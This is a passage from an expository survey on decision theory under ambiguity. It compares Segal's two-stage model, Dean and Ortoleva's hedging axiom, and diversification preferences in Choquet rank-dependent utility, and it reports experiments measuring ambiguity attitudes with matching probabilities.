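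The core of ν is still only one possible set of candidate probabilities. Ann would make the same choices if she thought every mixture of blue and yellow possible and weighted the lowest and highest chance of each event by 5/8 and 3/8 before squaring. The range from ¼ to 5/12 describes her actual uncertainty about the probability of blue only if she judges each act by its worst case.

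## Models that derive both attitudes from one cause

Every model so far explains Ellsberg's choices with something besides the risk distortion, such as a capacity, a second distortion function or a set of candidate probabilities. *The Ellsberg Paradox and Risk Aversion* (Segal, 1987) explains them with only the distortion and a belief about what the unknown chance of winning might be. It treats an ambiguous bet as a two-stage lottery. An imaginary first stage determines the chance of winning, and the second stage determines whether the bet wins. The person applies rank-dependent utility at both stages, with the same distortion function g.

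### The same distortion twice

Suppose a person has linear utility and g(p) = p². They think a bet on black that pays 1 has either a ¾ or a ¼ chance of winning, and that the two are equally likely.

1. If the chance is ¾, the bet is worth g(¾) = 0.5625. If it is ¼, the bet is worth g(¼) = 0.0625.
2. The bet is therefore an even chance of 0.5625 or 0.0625. The better value gets weight g(½) = 0.25 and the worse gets 0.75, so the bet is worth 0.25 × 0.5625 + 0.75 × 0.0625 = 0.1875.

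A known chance of ½ is worth g(½) = 0.25. A bet on either colour from the unknown urn is worth 0.1875, so this person prefers the known urn, although the model has no parameter for ambiguity. If g were the identity, all three bets would be worth 0.5.

The result depends on the person not averaging the two chances first. Averaging would give ½ and a value of 0.25. Decision theorists call this averaging "reduction of compound lotteries", and Segal's model does not assume it. The model keeps a form of independence, under which replacing a second-stage lottery with an equally good sure amount makes no difference. Segal presents this as a rational way to decide. In *Two Stage Lotteries Without the Reduction Axiom*, Segal (1990) went further and derived rank-dependent utility itself from a failure to reduce compound lotteries.

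Matching does not isolate an attitude to ambiguity in Segal's model, nor did it for people who value a bet under each candidate probability and then combine the values. The person above matches black to a known chance of √0.1875 ≈ 0.43. Two people with the same belief, who differ from this person only in how they treat known odds, get different results: one who cubes probabilities matches black to about 0.41, and one who doesn't distort them matches it to 0.5.

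### When the distortion is enough

Segal's conditions use the elasticity of a distortion, which is the percentage change in the weight when the probability rises by 1 per cent. *Cautious and Globally Ambiguity Averse* (Evren, 2017) restates the theorem, which assumes two states and a belief about the unknown chance that is symmetric around its mean. The person then finds a known chance equal to that mean at least as good as the ambiguous bet if g is convex and, as p rises, the elasticity of g never falls and the elasticity of 1 − g(1 − p) never rises.

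The first elasticity condition implies that g(a)g(b) is at most g(ab). If black has a chance of ⅔ or 0 with equal likelihood, as it might in Ellsberg's three-colour urn, the bet on black is worth g(½)g(⅔). The condition ensures that this is no more than g(⅓), the value of the bet on red. Squaring satisfies the condition with equality, since ¼ × 4/9 = 1/9 = g(⅓), so a person who squares probabilities is indifferent between red and black. The distortion g(p) = (eᵖ − 1)/(e − 1) has a rising elasticity and gives 0.208 for black and 0.230 for red. The second elasticity condition gives the corresponding result for bets whose chance of winning might be 1.

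A convex g does not guarantee that a person prefers known odds to an ambiguous bet with the same average odds. Suppose g is 0 up to a probability of 0.4 and then rises in a straight line to 1. An urn of blue and orange balls is equally likely to have an orange share of 0.6 or 0.2. The bet on orange is worth g(½)g(0.6) = 1/6 × 1/3 ≈ 0.06, but a known 40 per cent chance, the average of the two shares, is worth nothing, so the person prefers the ambiguous bet. Yet for either colour, the same person would rather bet on a known 50–50 urn than on this one, since a known even chance is worth 0.17 and the bet on blue only 0.11. Evren uses an example of this kind to point out that Ellsberg's choices do not show that someone would prefer known odds equal to their own average estimate.

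Acts with more than two outcomes cause a bigger problem. In another of Evren's examples, an urn holds four balls, with equal numbers of dark and light blue and equal numbers of dark and light yellow. The person thinks the balls are either all blue or all yellow, with equal likelihood. Let them square probabilities and have linear utility, and consider an act that pays 25 dollars on either blue, 100 on dark yellow and 0 on light yellow. If the balls are all blue, the act pays 25 dollars for certain. If they are all yellow, it is an even chance of 100 dollars, which is also worth 25. The act is therefore worth 25 dollars. With a known urn that holds one ball of each colour, it is worth only

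g(¼) × 100 + [g(¾) − g(¼)] × 25 = 6.25 + 12.50 = 18.75 dollars.

So the person prefers the unknown urn, even though squaring meets all of Segal's conditions. No other known urn would restore ambiguity aversion. A bet on any two colours in the unknown urn is worth as much as a known even chance, so a known urn can match the unknown urn for every pair only if it holds one ball of each colour.

Evren proves that a person is ambiguity averse under every such belief, with any number of states, if and only if their choices among lotteries satisfy negative certainty independence. This axiom requires that a lottery at least as good as a sure amount remain at least as good when both are mixed with the same third lottery. Rank-dependent utility satisfies it only when g is the identity, so a theorist who wants one cause to produce ambiguity aversion reliably has to give up the distortion function. The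 preferences that do satisfy the axiom belong to cautious expected utility, in which a person has several utility functions and values a lottery at the lowest sure amount that any of them gives.

A second theorem supports the link between the two attitudes more directly. If someone's choices among lotteries violate the independence axiom of expected utility in any way, then there is some belief about an unknown three-colour urn under which they prefer a known urn for bets on every colour, or prefer the unknown urn for bets on every colour. So a person who makes the Allais choices cannot be neutral to ambiguity under every belief, although they can be neutral if they feel sure of the urn's composition.

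### Known odds as a kind of ambiguity

Segal derives ambiguity attitude from risk attitude. Gumen, Ok and Savochkin (2014) do the reverse in *Decision-Making under Subjective Risk*. They start from remarks such as "I'm really not lucky when it comes to slot machines". People who say this may know the odds and still not expect them to apply to themselves.

Gumen and colleagues represent a lottery as an "info-act", which is an act together with the stated probability of each event it depends on. For example, a coin toss that wins 10 dollars or loses 5 becomes an act that pays 10 on heads and −5 on tails, with the information that each has a probability of ½. The person treats the stated probabilities as evidence and may form beliefs that differ from them. The main restriction is that two info-acts with the same payoffs at the same stated probabilities are equally good, however their events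 are labeled.

Gumen and colleagues' central theorem is that someone who ranks info-acts in an ambiguity-neutral way, and satisfies a standard monotonicity condition, maximises expected utility with the stated probabilities. For example, an ambiguity-neutral person has a single additive belief about whether a fair coin will land heads or tails. Since swapping the labels makes no difference, that belief must give each side ½. By the theorem, anyone who makes the Allais choices under the same monotonicity condition must be non-neutral to ambiguity. Gumen and colleagues conclude that the Allais paradox reflects the same kind of behaviour as Ellsberg's.

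The 2014 paper calls a person's risk preferences pessimistic if they come from a taste for hedging among info-acts. Under rank-dependent utility, risk preferences are pessimistic exactly when the distortion function g is convex, provided that the info-act preferences belong to a broad class that includes the Choquet and maxmin models. A separate result covers people who value a lottery at its expected payoff when it is the prize in every event. If such people like to hedge, they must also dislike spreading out a lottery's payoffs without changing the mean. The paper leaves open whether the converse holds.

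The argument relies on Ghirardato and Marinacci's narrow benchmark for neutrality. Someone who squares all probabilities is neutral to ambiguity under Epstein's wider benchmark, so the theorem would not apply. Info-act preferences are also hard to infer from ordinary choices. Gumen and colleagues describe three people who all rank lotteries by expected payoff, but one likes hedging, one dislikes it and one is indifferent. The three differ only when the prizes are themselves lotteries. Pessimism therefore has a definite meaning only relative to an assumed class of info-act preferences. Finally, every info-act comes with stated odds, so the framework explains why someone might distrust a coin but not why they would distrust an unfamiliar urn more.

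### A general taste for hedging

Dean and Ortoleva, in *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, cover both risk and ambiguity. Their acts assign a lottery to each state. They mix outcomes using utility midpoints, which they find from choices between coin-flip gambles, much as Van Oosten and Wang do.

Their new step is to mix lotteries. They consider every possible joint distribution, because the result depends on how the two lotteries' payoffs are related. Take an even chance of 10 dollars or nothing, with linear utility, and mix it in equal parts with a copy of itself. If both always pay at the same time, the mixture is the original lottery. If one pays exactly when the other doesn't, the mixture pays 5 dollars for certain. Someone who maximises expected utility is indifferent between these mixtures, but someone who squares probabilities values the original lottery at 2.50 dollars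 and the certain payment at 5.

The hedging axiom requires that if two acts are equally good, every mixture of them is at least as good as either. With five more conventional axioms, it is equivalent to the following representation:

V(f) = min over π in Π of E_π[U(f)], with U(ℓ) = min over ψ in Ψ of RDU_ψ(ℓ).

U(f) is the value of the lottery that f gives in each state, and RDU_ψ(ℓ) is the rank-dependent utility of a lottery ℓ under the distortion ψ. The set Π contains candidate probabilities over states, and the set Ψ contains convex distortion functions. The person judges events by the worst candidate probability and lotteries by the worst distortion. If Ψ contains only the identity, the model is maxmin expected utility.

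A set of distortions Ψ can describe a kind of pessimism that a single distortion cannot. Suppose two lotteries each have three equally likely prizes. The first pays 0, 1 or 10,000 dollars, and the second pays 0, 9,999 or 10,000. Rank-dependent utility, which uses a single distortion, must give the middle prize the same weight in both, although that prize is nearly worthless in the first and nearly the best in the second. Suppose instead that Ψ contains one distortion with ψ(⅓) = 0.05 and ψ(⅔) = 0.5, and another with ψ(⅓) = 0.2 and ψ(⅔) = 0.4. With linear utility, the first distortion gives the lower value for the first lottery, about 500 dollars, and the second gives the lower value for the second lottery, about 4,000 dollars. The person uses the lower value for each lottery, and so overweights both 0 and 1 dollar in the first but only 0 in the second.

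The axiom also rules out many people's preferences. Mixing a 10 per cent chance of 10 dollars with a copy that wins on different numbers gives a 20 per cent chance of 5 dollars. Under the distortion fitted to the CAC40 participant's choices, the original is worth about 2.08 dollars and the mixture 1.33. This preference for the long shot violates the axiom, as would the preferences of most people with an inverse-S distortion. Dean and Ortoleva acknowledge this and suggest restricting the axiom to some lotteries.

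They give another representation that is close to Gumen and colleagues' view. The person imagines that each lottery is decided by drawing a ball from an urn. Each prize's share of the balls matches its probability, but the person suspects that the balls with good prizes are less likely to be drawn. Both representations describe the same choices, which supports Ghirardato and Marinacci's doubt that preferences alone can distinguish someone who distorts the odds from someone who distrusts them.

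### Why hedging does not ensure Ellsberg's choices

As in Wang's theory and in Laeven and Stadje's, the distortion does not apply to the probabilities of states. If Π contains only the measure that gives black and red ½ each, and Ψ contains only p², then a bet on either color from the urn for a prize of 1 is worth 0.5, and a bet on a coin toss for the same prize is worth 0.25. The person satisfies the hedging axiom but prefers betting on the urn to betting on the coin.

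This can happen because the axiom is equivalent to two independent conditions, one for lotteries and one for acts that pay a sure amount in each state. The axiom makes a person pessimistic in both domains, but Ellsberg's choices require more pessimism about the urn than about the coin. So a preference for hedging implies both attitudes but doesn't determine which is stronger.

Dean and Ortoleva add an axiom called preference for objective risk. It requires that, for some probability measure π over states, the person finds every act no better than the lottery it would become if π gave the known odds. In their model, this holds exactly when Π contains some π along with every measure produced by distorting that π with a function from Ψ, for each possible ranking of the states. In the example, distorting (½, ½) by p² gives (¼, ¾) if black is the better outcome and (¾, ¼) if red is. Once Π contains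 both, neither bet on the urn is worth more than 0.25, and the coin is at least as good. If Π also contains (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), each bet is worth 0.2 and the person strictly prefers the coin.

The axiom is equivalent to ambiguity aversion measured against people who treat events the same way as known odds. But it makes Π a mixture of risk attitude and ambiguity attitude. The set of candidates in Wang's theory was also a mixture of the two for someone who treats an index just like a coin.

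### One cause or two components

Dean and Ortoleva report from an earlier experiment that people who make the Allais choices also tend to make Ellsberg's. The argument against separation is that, if this pattern holds, a model with g and ν can represent it but not explain it. Segal's model explains it but rules out combinations of risk and ambiguity attitudes that separate components allow.

| Model | Expected utility for known odds, with Ellsberg's choices | Allais's choices, with a preference for the unknown urn on either colour | Gamble with known odds in two stages |
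|---|---|---|---|
| Segal, with his conditions on g and a symmetric belief | Impossible | Impossible | No better than the equivalent one-stage gamble |
| Dean and Ortoleva, hedging only | Possible | Possible | No prediction |
| Dean and Ortoleva, with preference for objective risk | Possible | Impossible | No prediction |
| Choquet rank-dependent utility | Possible | Possible | Equal to the one-stage gamble |

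For example, g(p) = p² with ν(black) = ν(red) = 0.6 describes someone who is pessimistic about known odds and likes ambiguity. If the belief about the urn is symmetric, Segal's model cannot describe this person.

Two-stage gambles are the most direct test. In one such gamble, a coin decides whether a person draws from an urn with a winning share of ¾ or one with ¼. With g(p) = p², Segal's model values this gamble at 0.1875, while Choquet rank-dependent utility values it at 0.25 because all the odds are known. Segal's model does not require a person to value the two-stage gamble and the unknown urn equally, because the person's belief about the unknown urn may differ. It does rule out someone who values two-stage gambles like their one-stage equivalents and yet prefers the known urn. The compound-risk experiments described earlier found people who reduced such gambles but were not neutral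 to ambiguity, which counts against a single cause for everyone.

Both attitudes could also come from a single cause other than the distortion function. Halevy and Feltkamp (2005), in *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty Aversion*, show that ordinary risk aversion can produce ambiguity aversion if people see Ellsberg's problem as a bundle of positively correlated problems. Suppose someone expects a bet on black to apply to two draws, with replacement, and to pay 100 dollars for each black ball. If the unknown urn is equally likely to be all black or all red, the bet pays 200 dollars or nothing with equal chances. With a known 50–50 urn, it pays 200, 100 or 0 dollars with chances of ¼, ½ and ¼, which has the same mean but less spread. With square-root utility, the unknown urn has an expected utility of about 7.1 and the known urn about 8.5. This person doesn't distort probabilities and reduces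 compound lotteries correctly, so they would pass the two-stage test and still prefer the known urn. But the preference should weaken if an experimenter convinces them that there will be only one draw.

Another test is to vary the uncertainty about the urn. If the chance of winning is ½ + d or ½ − d with equal likelihood, someone who squares probabilities values the bet in Segal's model at ¼ − d/2 + d². This is lowest at d = ¼ and returns to ¼, the value of a known even chance, at d = ½, so an urn that is all black or all red should be as attractive as a 50–50 urn. In the smooth ambiguity model, by contrast, the bet keeps getting worse as d rises, because the model applies a concave function to the expected utility under each candidate probability and averages the results. *Second-Order Representations* (Evren, 2024) places both models in one framework, where Segal's model requires people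 to be indifferent about which stage resolves the uncertainty when only one stage has any. The paper also shows how to recover a person's belief about the unknown chance from how their choices change after news such as "at least 30 per cent of the balls are red", which would remove much of the freedom to choose a belief that fits.

Acts with three outcomes can also distinguish Segal's model from every Choquet model. On the blue and yellow urn, someone who squares probabilities gives dark yellow a weight of 1/16 and "dark yellow or blue" a weight of 7/16. A Choquet model with these weights values the earlier act at 100 × 1/16 + 25 × 6/16 ≈ 15.63 dollars, while Segal's model values it at 25. The value for the known urn is 18.75, so the known urn is better for this act in the Choquet model and worse in Segal's, even though the two models give the same value to every single-prize bet on the blue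 and yellow urn.

One can also check whether a measured g is strong enough to produce the measured ambiguity aversion. For the CAC40 participant, g(¼) ≈ 0.29, g(½) ≈ 0.41 and g(¾) ≈ 0.55. If this person thought an index event was equally likely to have a probability of ¼ or ¾, Segal's model would value a bet on it at 0.41 × 0.55 + 0.59 × 0.29 ≈ 0.40, equivalent to a match of about 0.48. No other belief symmetric around ½ brings the match below about 0.47. The fitted match was 0.35, so applying the risk distortion twice accounts for only a small part of this person's aversion to betting on the index.

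## What a taste for diversification reveals

Someone indifferent between a $100 bet on black and a $100 bet on red may still prefer half of each, which pays $50 whatever the colour. Schmeidler called this taste for mixing "uncertainty aversion". *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015) quotes his explanation that "smoothing or averaging utility distributions makes the decision maker better off". It also states that, in Choquet expected utility, people have this taste exactly when their capacity is supermodular.

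The same taste for diversification can appear when nothing is ambiguous. With a fair coin, someone with linear utility who squares probabilities values a 100-dollar bet on either side at 25 dollars, but values half of each bet together at 50 dollars, because that combination pays 50 dollars however the coin lands.

### Mixing when the odds are known

Economists have long linked diversification to risk aversion when the odds are known. A weakly risk-averse person never prefers a lottery to receiving its expected payoff for certain. A strongly risk-averse person also never prefers to spread a lottery's payoffs further around the same mean. Eddie Dekel proved in 1989 that someone who likes every mix of equally good lotteries must be strongly risk averse.

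Few people like to diversify in every case, so He, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Diversification Preferences and Risk Attitudes*, asked what narrower preferences for diversification reveal. They show that a person is weakly risk averse if they like to mix two lotteries that have the same distribution but move in opposite directions, as bets on heads and tails do. The proof repeatedly averages a lottery with its mirror image, which keeps the mean the same while the payoffs converge to it. The person likes each new lottery at least as much as the one before, so they like the sure mean at least as much as the original lottery.

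A taste for mixing all exchangeable pairs of lotteries, whose joint distribution stays the same when the two lotteries swap places, is equivalent to strong risk aversion. But He and colleagues show that even strongly risk-seeking people can have a taste for mixing comonotonic pairs, so that taste does not reveal risk aversion. An observer therefore has to know how the mixed lotteries move together before inferring risk attitude.

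### The condition in Choquet rank-dependent utility

Van Oosten and Wang call a person diversification seeking if, whenever acts X and Y are equally good, λX + (1 − λ)Y is at least as good as X for every λ between 0 and 1. These mixtures combine amounts of money, whereas Dean and Ortoleva's hedging axiom mixes utilities. Van Oosten and Wang's Proposition 8, which relies on a 2019 theorem by Wakker and Yang, states that a person with Choquet rank-dependent preferences is diversification seeking if and only if u is concave and the event weight W = g∘ν is supermodular.

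With linear utility, supermodularity follows from a taste for diversification. Suppose events A and B have equal weights, and consider an equal mix of a 1-dollar bet on A and a 1-dollar bet on B. The mix pays 1 dollar if both events happen and 50 cents if only one does, so it is worth ½W(A∪B) + ½W(A∩B). A diversification seeker must find this at least as good as either bet alone, which is worth ½W(A) + ½W(B) because the weights are equal. Doubling both sides gives the supermodular inequality, W(A∪B) + W(A∩B) ≥ W(A) + W(B). If the bets are not equally good, adding a sure payment to the worse one makes them so, and the same inequality follows.

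The condition also restricts g. Let C, D and E be events that exclude one another, where C has a known probability p, and D and E each have a known probability q. On such events ν equals the stated odds, so supermodularity applied to "C or D" and "C or E" gives

g(p + q) − g(p) ≤ g(p + 2q) − g(p + q).

Each further step of size q must add at least as much weight as the one before, so g is convex. In this model, a person is strongly risk averse exactly when g is convex and u is concave. Every diversification seeker is therefore strongly risk averse, and nobody with an inverse-S distortion is a diversification seeker, whatever their ambiguity attitude.

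Risk attitude and ambiguity attitude both contribute to the value of a hedge. In Ellsberg's urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow, consider a 100-dollar bet on blue, an equally good bet on yellow, and a hedge made up of half of each bet. The table assumes linear utility and a matching probability of ⅔ for "blue or yellow". Its last row uses Ann's g and ν.

| Treatment of known odds | ν(blue) = ν(yellow) | One bet | Half of each | Gain from mixing |
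|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes them at face value | ⅓ | $33.33 | $33.33 | $0 |
| Takes them at face value | ¼ | $25.00 | $33.33 | $8.33 |
| Squares them | ⅓ | $11.11 | $22.22 | $11.11 |
| Squares them | ¼ | $6.25 | $22.22 | $15.97 |

The person in the third row is neutral to ambiguity but gains more from mixing than the person in the second row, who is averse to ambiguity and neutral to risk.

Theorem 4 in Van Oosten and Wang shows that a strongly risk-averse person whose ν is supermodular is diversification seeking, a sufficient condition that treats the two attitudes separately. The proof requires showing that a convex g preserves supermodularity. Write a for ν(A∩B) and d for ν(A∪B). Since ν is supermodular, ν(B) is at most a + d − ν(A). The numbers ν(A) and a + d − ν(A) lie between a and d and have the same sum, so convexity gives g(ν(A)) + g(a + d − ν(A)) ≤ g(a) + g(d). Replacing a + d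 − ν(A) with the smaller or equal ν(B) cannot raise the left side, so g(ν(A)) + g(ν(B)) ≤ g(a) + g(d), and g∘ν is supermodular.

### Hedging by someone who likes ambiguity

The sufficient condition is not necessary, as the earlier example of the person who squares probabilities shows. For this person, a bet on either colour in a two-colour urn of unknown composition is equivalent to a bet with a known 0.6 chance of winning. These matching probabilities sum to 1.2, so the person is not ambiguity averse. With linear utility, a 100-dollar bet on either colour is worth 0.6² × 100 = 36 dollars, while the same bet on a fair coin is worth 25 dollars. But half of each colour bet together pay 50 dollars for certain, which is more than either bet is worth alone, so this person hedges.

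The person gains 14 dollars from hedging the urn, compared with 25 dollars from hedging the coin. Their taste for ambiguity makes the urn hedge less valuable, but they still gain from it because their pessimism about all odds has a larger effect. With this g, they gain from hedging the two colours as long as the colours' common matching probability is below √½, or about 0.71.

Two colours do not make a complete example, because the model also needs known events of every probability, and the person must like mixes of acts that combine a colour with, say, a random number. Van Oosten and Wang supply the full construction as their Example 3. A simple case of it gives each colour a reference probability of ½, independent of the random number generator, and defines the event weight as

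W(A) = ½g(Q(A | black)) + ½g(Q(A | red)).

The weight of an event A is found by distorting its chance given each colour, then averaging over the colours without further distortion. An event that depends only on the generator has the same chance p given either colour, so its weight is g(p) and its matching probability is p, as the model requires. Black has a chance of 1 given black and 0 given red, so its weight is ½. If g squares probabilities, its matching probability is about 0.71. The chances given each colour are additive, so the convex g makes the distorted chances supermodular, and their average is supermodular too. With a concave u, the person is therefore diversification seeking for all acts, even though the matching probabilities of black and red sum to about 1.41.

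The weights in the 0.6 illustration come from the same idea. If W gets a share of 0.44 and g(Q(A)) a share of 0.56, their average gives each colour a weight of 0.44 × 0.5 + 0.56 × 0.25 = 0.36. This average is still supermodular and agrees with g on known events, so the illustration also extends to a full set of acts.

Van Oosten and Wang then keep ν and replace the risk preferences in their example with expected value. Someone with these preferences never gains from mixing equally good acts that depend only on the ambiguous events, and sometimes loses. In the 0.6 illustration, each bet would be worth 60 dollars and the mix only 50. So two people can have the same matching probability for every event but disagree about whether to hedge.

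Under Schmeidler's definition, the person who squares probabilities is still uncertainty averse. One can use the term that way, but it then covers someone who would give up a fair coin toss to bet on an urn of unknown composition.

### Where the inference works

In Choquet expected utility, g is the identity, so a taste for diversification requires ν itself to be supermodular. Every supermodular capacity has a non-empty core, so in this model a taste for diversification does imply ambiguity aversion, and Schmeidler's reading is correct.

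Even in this model, the inference requires a taste for mixing any equally good acts, which a few observed hedges do not establish. Suppose someone does not distort known probabilities, has square-root utility and matches each colour to 0.6. A 100-dollar bet has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6, so it is again worth 36 dollars, and the person again prefers the sure 50. Now suppose one act pays 121 dollars on black and 100 on red, and the other pays the reverse. Each has a value of 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 10 = 10.6, equivalent to 112.36 dollars, while half of each pays only 110.50. The person turns down this hedge because the curvature of utility matters little when the payoffs are close together. Someone with linear utility who squares probabilities would value each act at 107.56 dollars and accept the hedge.

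Ambiguity aversion does not imply a taste for diversification either. Consider again the urn in which 50 of 100 balls are red or black and 50 are green or black. A risk-neutral person who gives every event its lowest possible chance is ambiguity averse, since every possible composition of the urn lies in the core of ν. Bets of 100 dollars on "red or black" and on "green or black" have known odds and are worth 50 dollars each. Half of each gives the earlier three-outcome act on this urn, whose odds depend on the unknown number of black balls, and the person values it at only 25 dollars.

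For a risk-neutral person, ambiguity aversion is equivalent to a weaker form of the taste for diversification, which Alain Chateauneuf and Jean-Marc Tallon call sure diversification. It requires only that when a mix of equally good acts removes all uncertainty, the person finds the resulting sure amount at least as good as each of those acts.

### Other attitudes to risk

Van Oosten and Wang also study diversification in *Aggregate then evaluate*, where each act gets a single distribution and the attitude to risk need not be rank-dependent. They prove in Theorem 3 that, when the odds are known, a person likes every mix of equally good lotteries if and only if they are strongly risk averse and like mixes of equally good comonotonic lotteries. Under rank-dependent utility, the second condition follows from the first because strong risk aversion makes u concave. Under other rules, the second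 may fail even when the first holds, which is why Dekel found that a taste for diversification is in general stronger than strong risk aversion.

If the person meets both conditions and ν is supermodular, the taste for mixing extends to all acts. Theorem 5 in the same paper explains the role of ν by comparing two procedures. The first mixes two acts and then finds the distribution of the mixture. The second finds a distribution for each act and averages the two percentile by percentile. Supermodularity holds exactly when the first procedure always gives a distribution that every strongly risk-averse person finds at least as good as the one from the second. The sufficient condition for diversification therefore does not depend on rank-dependent utility.

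Van Oosten and Wang show that a person can like every mix of lotteries with known odds and still refuse to hedge an ambiguous event. For example, someone might square probabilities and find a 100-dollar bet on either colour as good as a known 0.84 chance of winning 100 dollars. They would value each bet at about 71 dollars, so they would prefer either one to the sure 50 dollars from hedging.

Outside the Choquet version, people who follow expected utility when the odds are known can like hedging without being averse to ambiguity. In another example, *Aggregate then evaluate* averages an act's percentiles under two probability measures. Suppose one measure gives black a probability of ¾ and the other ¼. A 100-dollar bet on black then has the same distribution as a lottery that pays 100 dollars with probability ¼, 50 with probability ½ and nothing with probability ¼. So does the bet on red.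 With square-root utility, each bet is worth about 36 dollars, compared with 25 for a fair coin toss and 50 for half of each bet. This person is diversification seeking for all acts, yet prefers the unknown urn to the coin. The inference from hedging to ambiguity aversion in Choquet expected utility therefore depends on the Choquet treatment of ambiguity as well as on expected utility for known odds.

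### What an observer would have to add

An investor who splits savings between two funds, or buys a hedge, may be risk averse, ambiguity averse or both. Reluctance to trade does not separate the two attitudes either. The person with matches of 0.6 would buy a 100-dollar claim on black only for less than 36 dollars, and would sell one only for more than 64, because the loss on black has a weight of 1 − 0.36. This gap is not due to dislike of the unknown urn, since the gap for a claim on a coin toss is wider, from 25 to 75 dollars.

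Hedges are still useful for detecting departures from expected utility. *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms* (Principi, Wakker and Wang, 2023) shows that the critical tests of several classical axioms involve acts that vary in opposite directions. But when a person fails such a test, we cannot identify the cause from the hedge alone.

Comparing hedging under unknown odds with hedging under known odds can separate ambiguity attitude from risk attitude. Suppose a person finds bets on black and red from an urn with unknown odds equally good, and an experimenter offers them the same prizes on a fair coin. Holding half of each bet pays the same sure amount in both cases, so hedging is worth more with the urn exactly when a bet on a single colour is worth less than a bet on the coin. In a Choquet rank-dependent model, that happens exactly when the colour's matching probability is below ½,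 whatever u and g are. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) make a comparison of this kind between portfolio choices with two unknown probabilities and choices in an otherwise identical experiment with known odds.

With more than two colours, the experimenter needs matches for single colours and for their unions, because complementary matches can sum to 1 even when ν is not additive. The experimenter can then obtain u and g from lottery choices with known odds, and use them to calculate how much the person would hedge if their matching probabilities were additive. Any difference between that amount and the amount they actually hedge comes from ambiguity.

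## What experiments find about the two attitudes

Experimenters separate people's beliefs from their attitudes to risk and ambiguity in two ways. Some first infer a person's subjective probabilities from their choices, then fit a distortion function to each source of uncertainty. Others collect matching probabilities for a set of events chosen so that beliefs cancel out.

### Splitting events until the bets are equally good

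Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues (2011) used the first method in *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty*, the study that produced the CAC40 curves discussed earlier. In its main experiment, 62 students bet on the change in the CAC40, the temperature in Paris and the temperature in a remote country, all for a day about three months ahead.

Suppose a student would rather bet 1,000 euros on the temperature in Paris being above 15 degrees than below it, but would rather bet on it being below 25 degrees than above it. The two bets must be equally good at some temperature between 15 and 25 degrees, which the experimenters found by narrowing the range through repeated choices. If it is 21 degrees, then "below 21" and "above 21" each have a subjective probability of ½. The experimenters split each half in the same way to get quarters, and then split the two outer quarters to get eighths, all without the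 student stating a probability.

The method works only if the pieces behave like equally probable events. As one check, the experimenters asked each student for the temperature that splits the two middle quarters evenly, which should match the original midpoint. Three sources and two groups, one playing for real money and one making hypothetical choices, gave six cases to check. Five passed, and the experimenters dropped the sixth, hypothetical bets on foreign temperature. The students' median beliefs about Paris temperatures matched the historical record well. For the CAC40, they expected rises more often than falls, and large changes more often than occurred that year.

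The experimenters next found the sure amount that each student considered as good as a 1,000-euro bet on an event. They estimated utility as a power function, u(x) = x^ρ, from gambles with known 50-50 odds. The event's weight is the sure amount divided by 1,000, raised to the power ρ. The median ρ was 0.75 among students playing for real money. If a student with this ρ considers 300 euros as good as a bet on an event with a subjective probability of ½, the event's weight is 0.3^0.75 ≈ 0.41.

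To summarise each curve, Abdellaoui and colleagues fitted a straight line c + sp to the weights between 0 and 1. Their index of insensitivity is a = 1 − s, which is larger when the line is flatter. Their index of pessimism is b = 1 − s − 2c, which is twice the distance by which the line falls below ½ at p = ½. For the students playing for real money, the average curves had these values:

| Source | Insensitivity a | Pessimism b |
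|---|---|---|
| Known odds | 0.30 | −0.11 |
| Paris temperature | 0.39 | −0.01 |
| CAC40 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Foreign temperature | 0.29 | 0.06 |

Pessimism differed significantly between sources and was lowest for known odds, but insensitivity did not differ significantly. The weights for foreign temperature were below those for known odds at every probability tested, while those for Paris were significantly lower only above ½. In the group that made hypothetical choices, the curves did not differ significantly between sources.

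A second experiment applied the same analysis to Ellsberg's urns, with 67 students. The known urn held eight balls of eight different colours. The unknown urn also held eight balls, but some colours might appear several times and others not at all. These are the median weights:

| Winning colours | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known urn | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
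| Unknown urn | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

The weights for the two urns differ significantly only when five or more colours win. Interpolating between the known urn's weights gives the known chance that someone with these median weights would consider equivalent to a bet on the unknown urn. That chance is about 0.80, instead of 0.875, when seven colours win, and exactly 0.125 when one colour wins. Ambiguity aversion lowers all the weights for the unknown urn, while insensitivity raises the small ones and lowers the large ones, so the two effects roughly cancel when winning is unlikely.

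Here the experimenters estimated a separate utility function for each urn and found no difference between the functions. This is evidence against models that explain ambiguity aversion by applying an extra curved function to utility, because that function should have made the estimated utility more curved for the unknown urn. However, all the bets had only two outcomes. As Abdellaoui and colleagues note, most theories value such bets by the same formula, so neither experiment can distinguish between those theories.

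### Two indexes in which beliefs cancel out

Splitting events is slow, and one student in the CAC40 experiment needed almost two hours. *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events* (Baillon, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced two indexes that can be calculated without measuring beliefs, utility or the risk distortion.

The experimenter divides the possibilities into three events, such as a stock index falling, staying about level and rising. The participant gives a matching probability for each event and for each union of two. Let S be the sum of the three matches for single events, and let U be the sum of the three matches for unions. The indexes are

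aversion: b = 1 − (S + U)/3,

insensitivity: a = 1 − (U − S).

For someone neutral to ambiguity, the matches are ordinary probabilities. The matches for the single events then sum to 1 and those for the unions sum to 2, because each event belongs to two unions, so both indexes are 0. The index b is positive when matches are too low on average, and a is positive when they rise too little as a second event is added to the first.

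Suppose a person assigns the three events subjective probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and their matching probability for an event of probability p is 0.15 + 0.6p. The matching probabilities of the single events are then 0.27, 0.33 and 0.45, so S = 1.05. The unions have probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 and matching probabilities of 0.63, 0.57 and 0.45, so U = 1.65. This gives b = 1 − 2.70/3 = 0.10 and a = 1 − 0.60 = 0.40.

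Suppose the person's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 instead. The individual matches change, but S is still 1.05 and U is still 1.65, because the underlying probabilities always add up to 1 for S and 2 for U. *Belief hedges* (2021) develops this idea of combining events so that beliefs offset one another, and extends it to all the popular theories of ambiguity.

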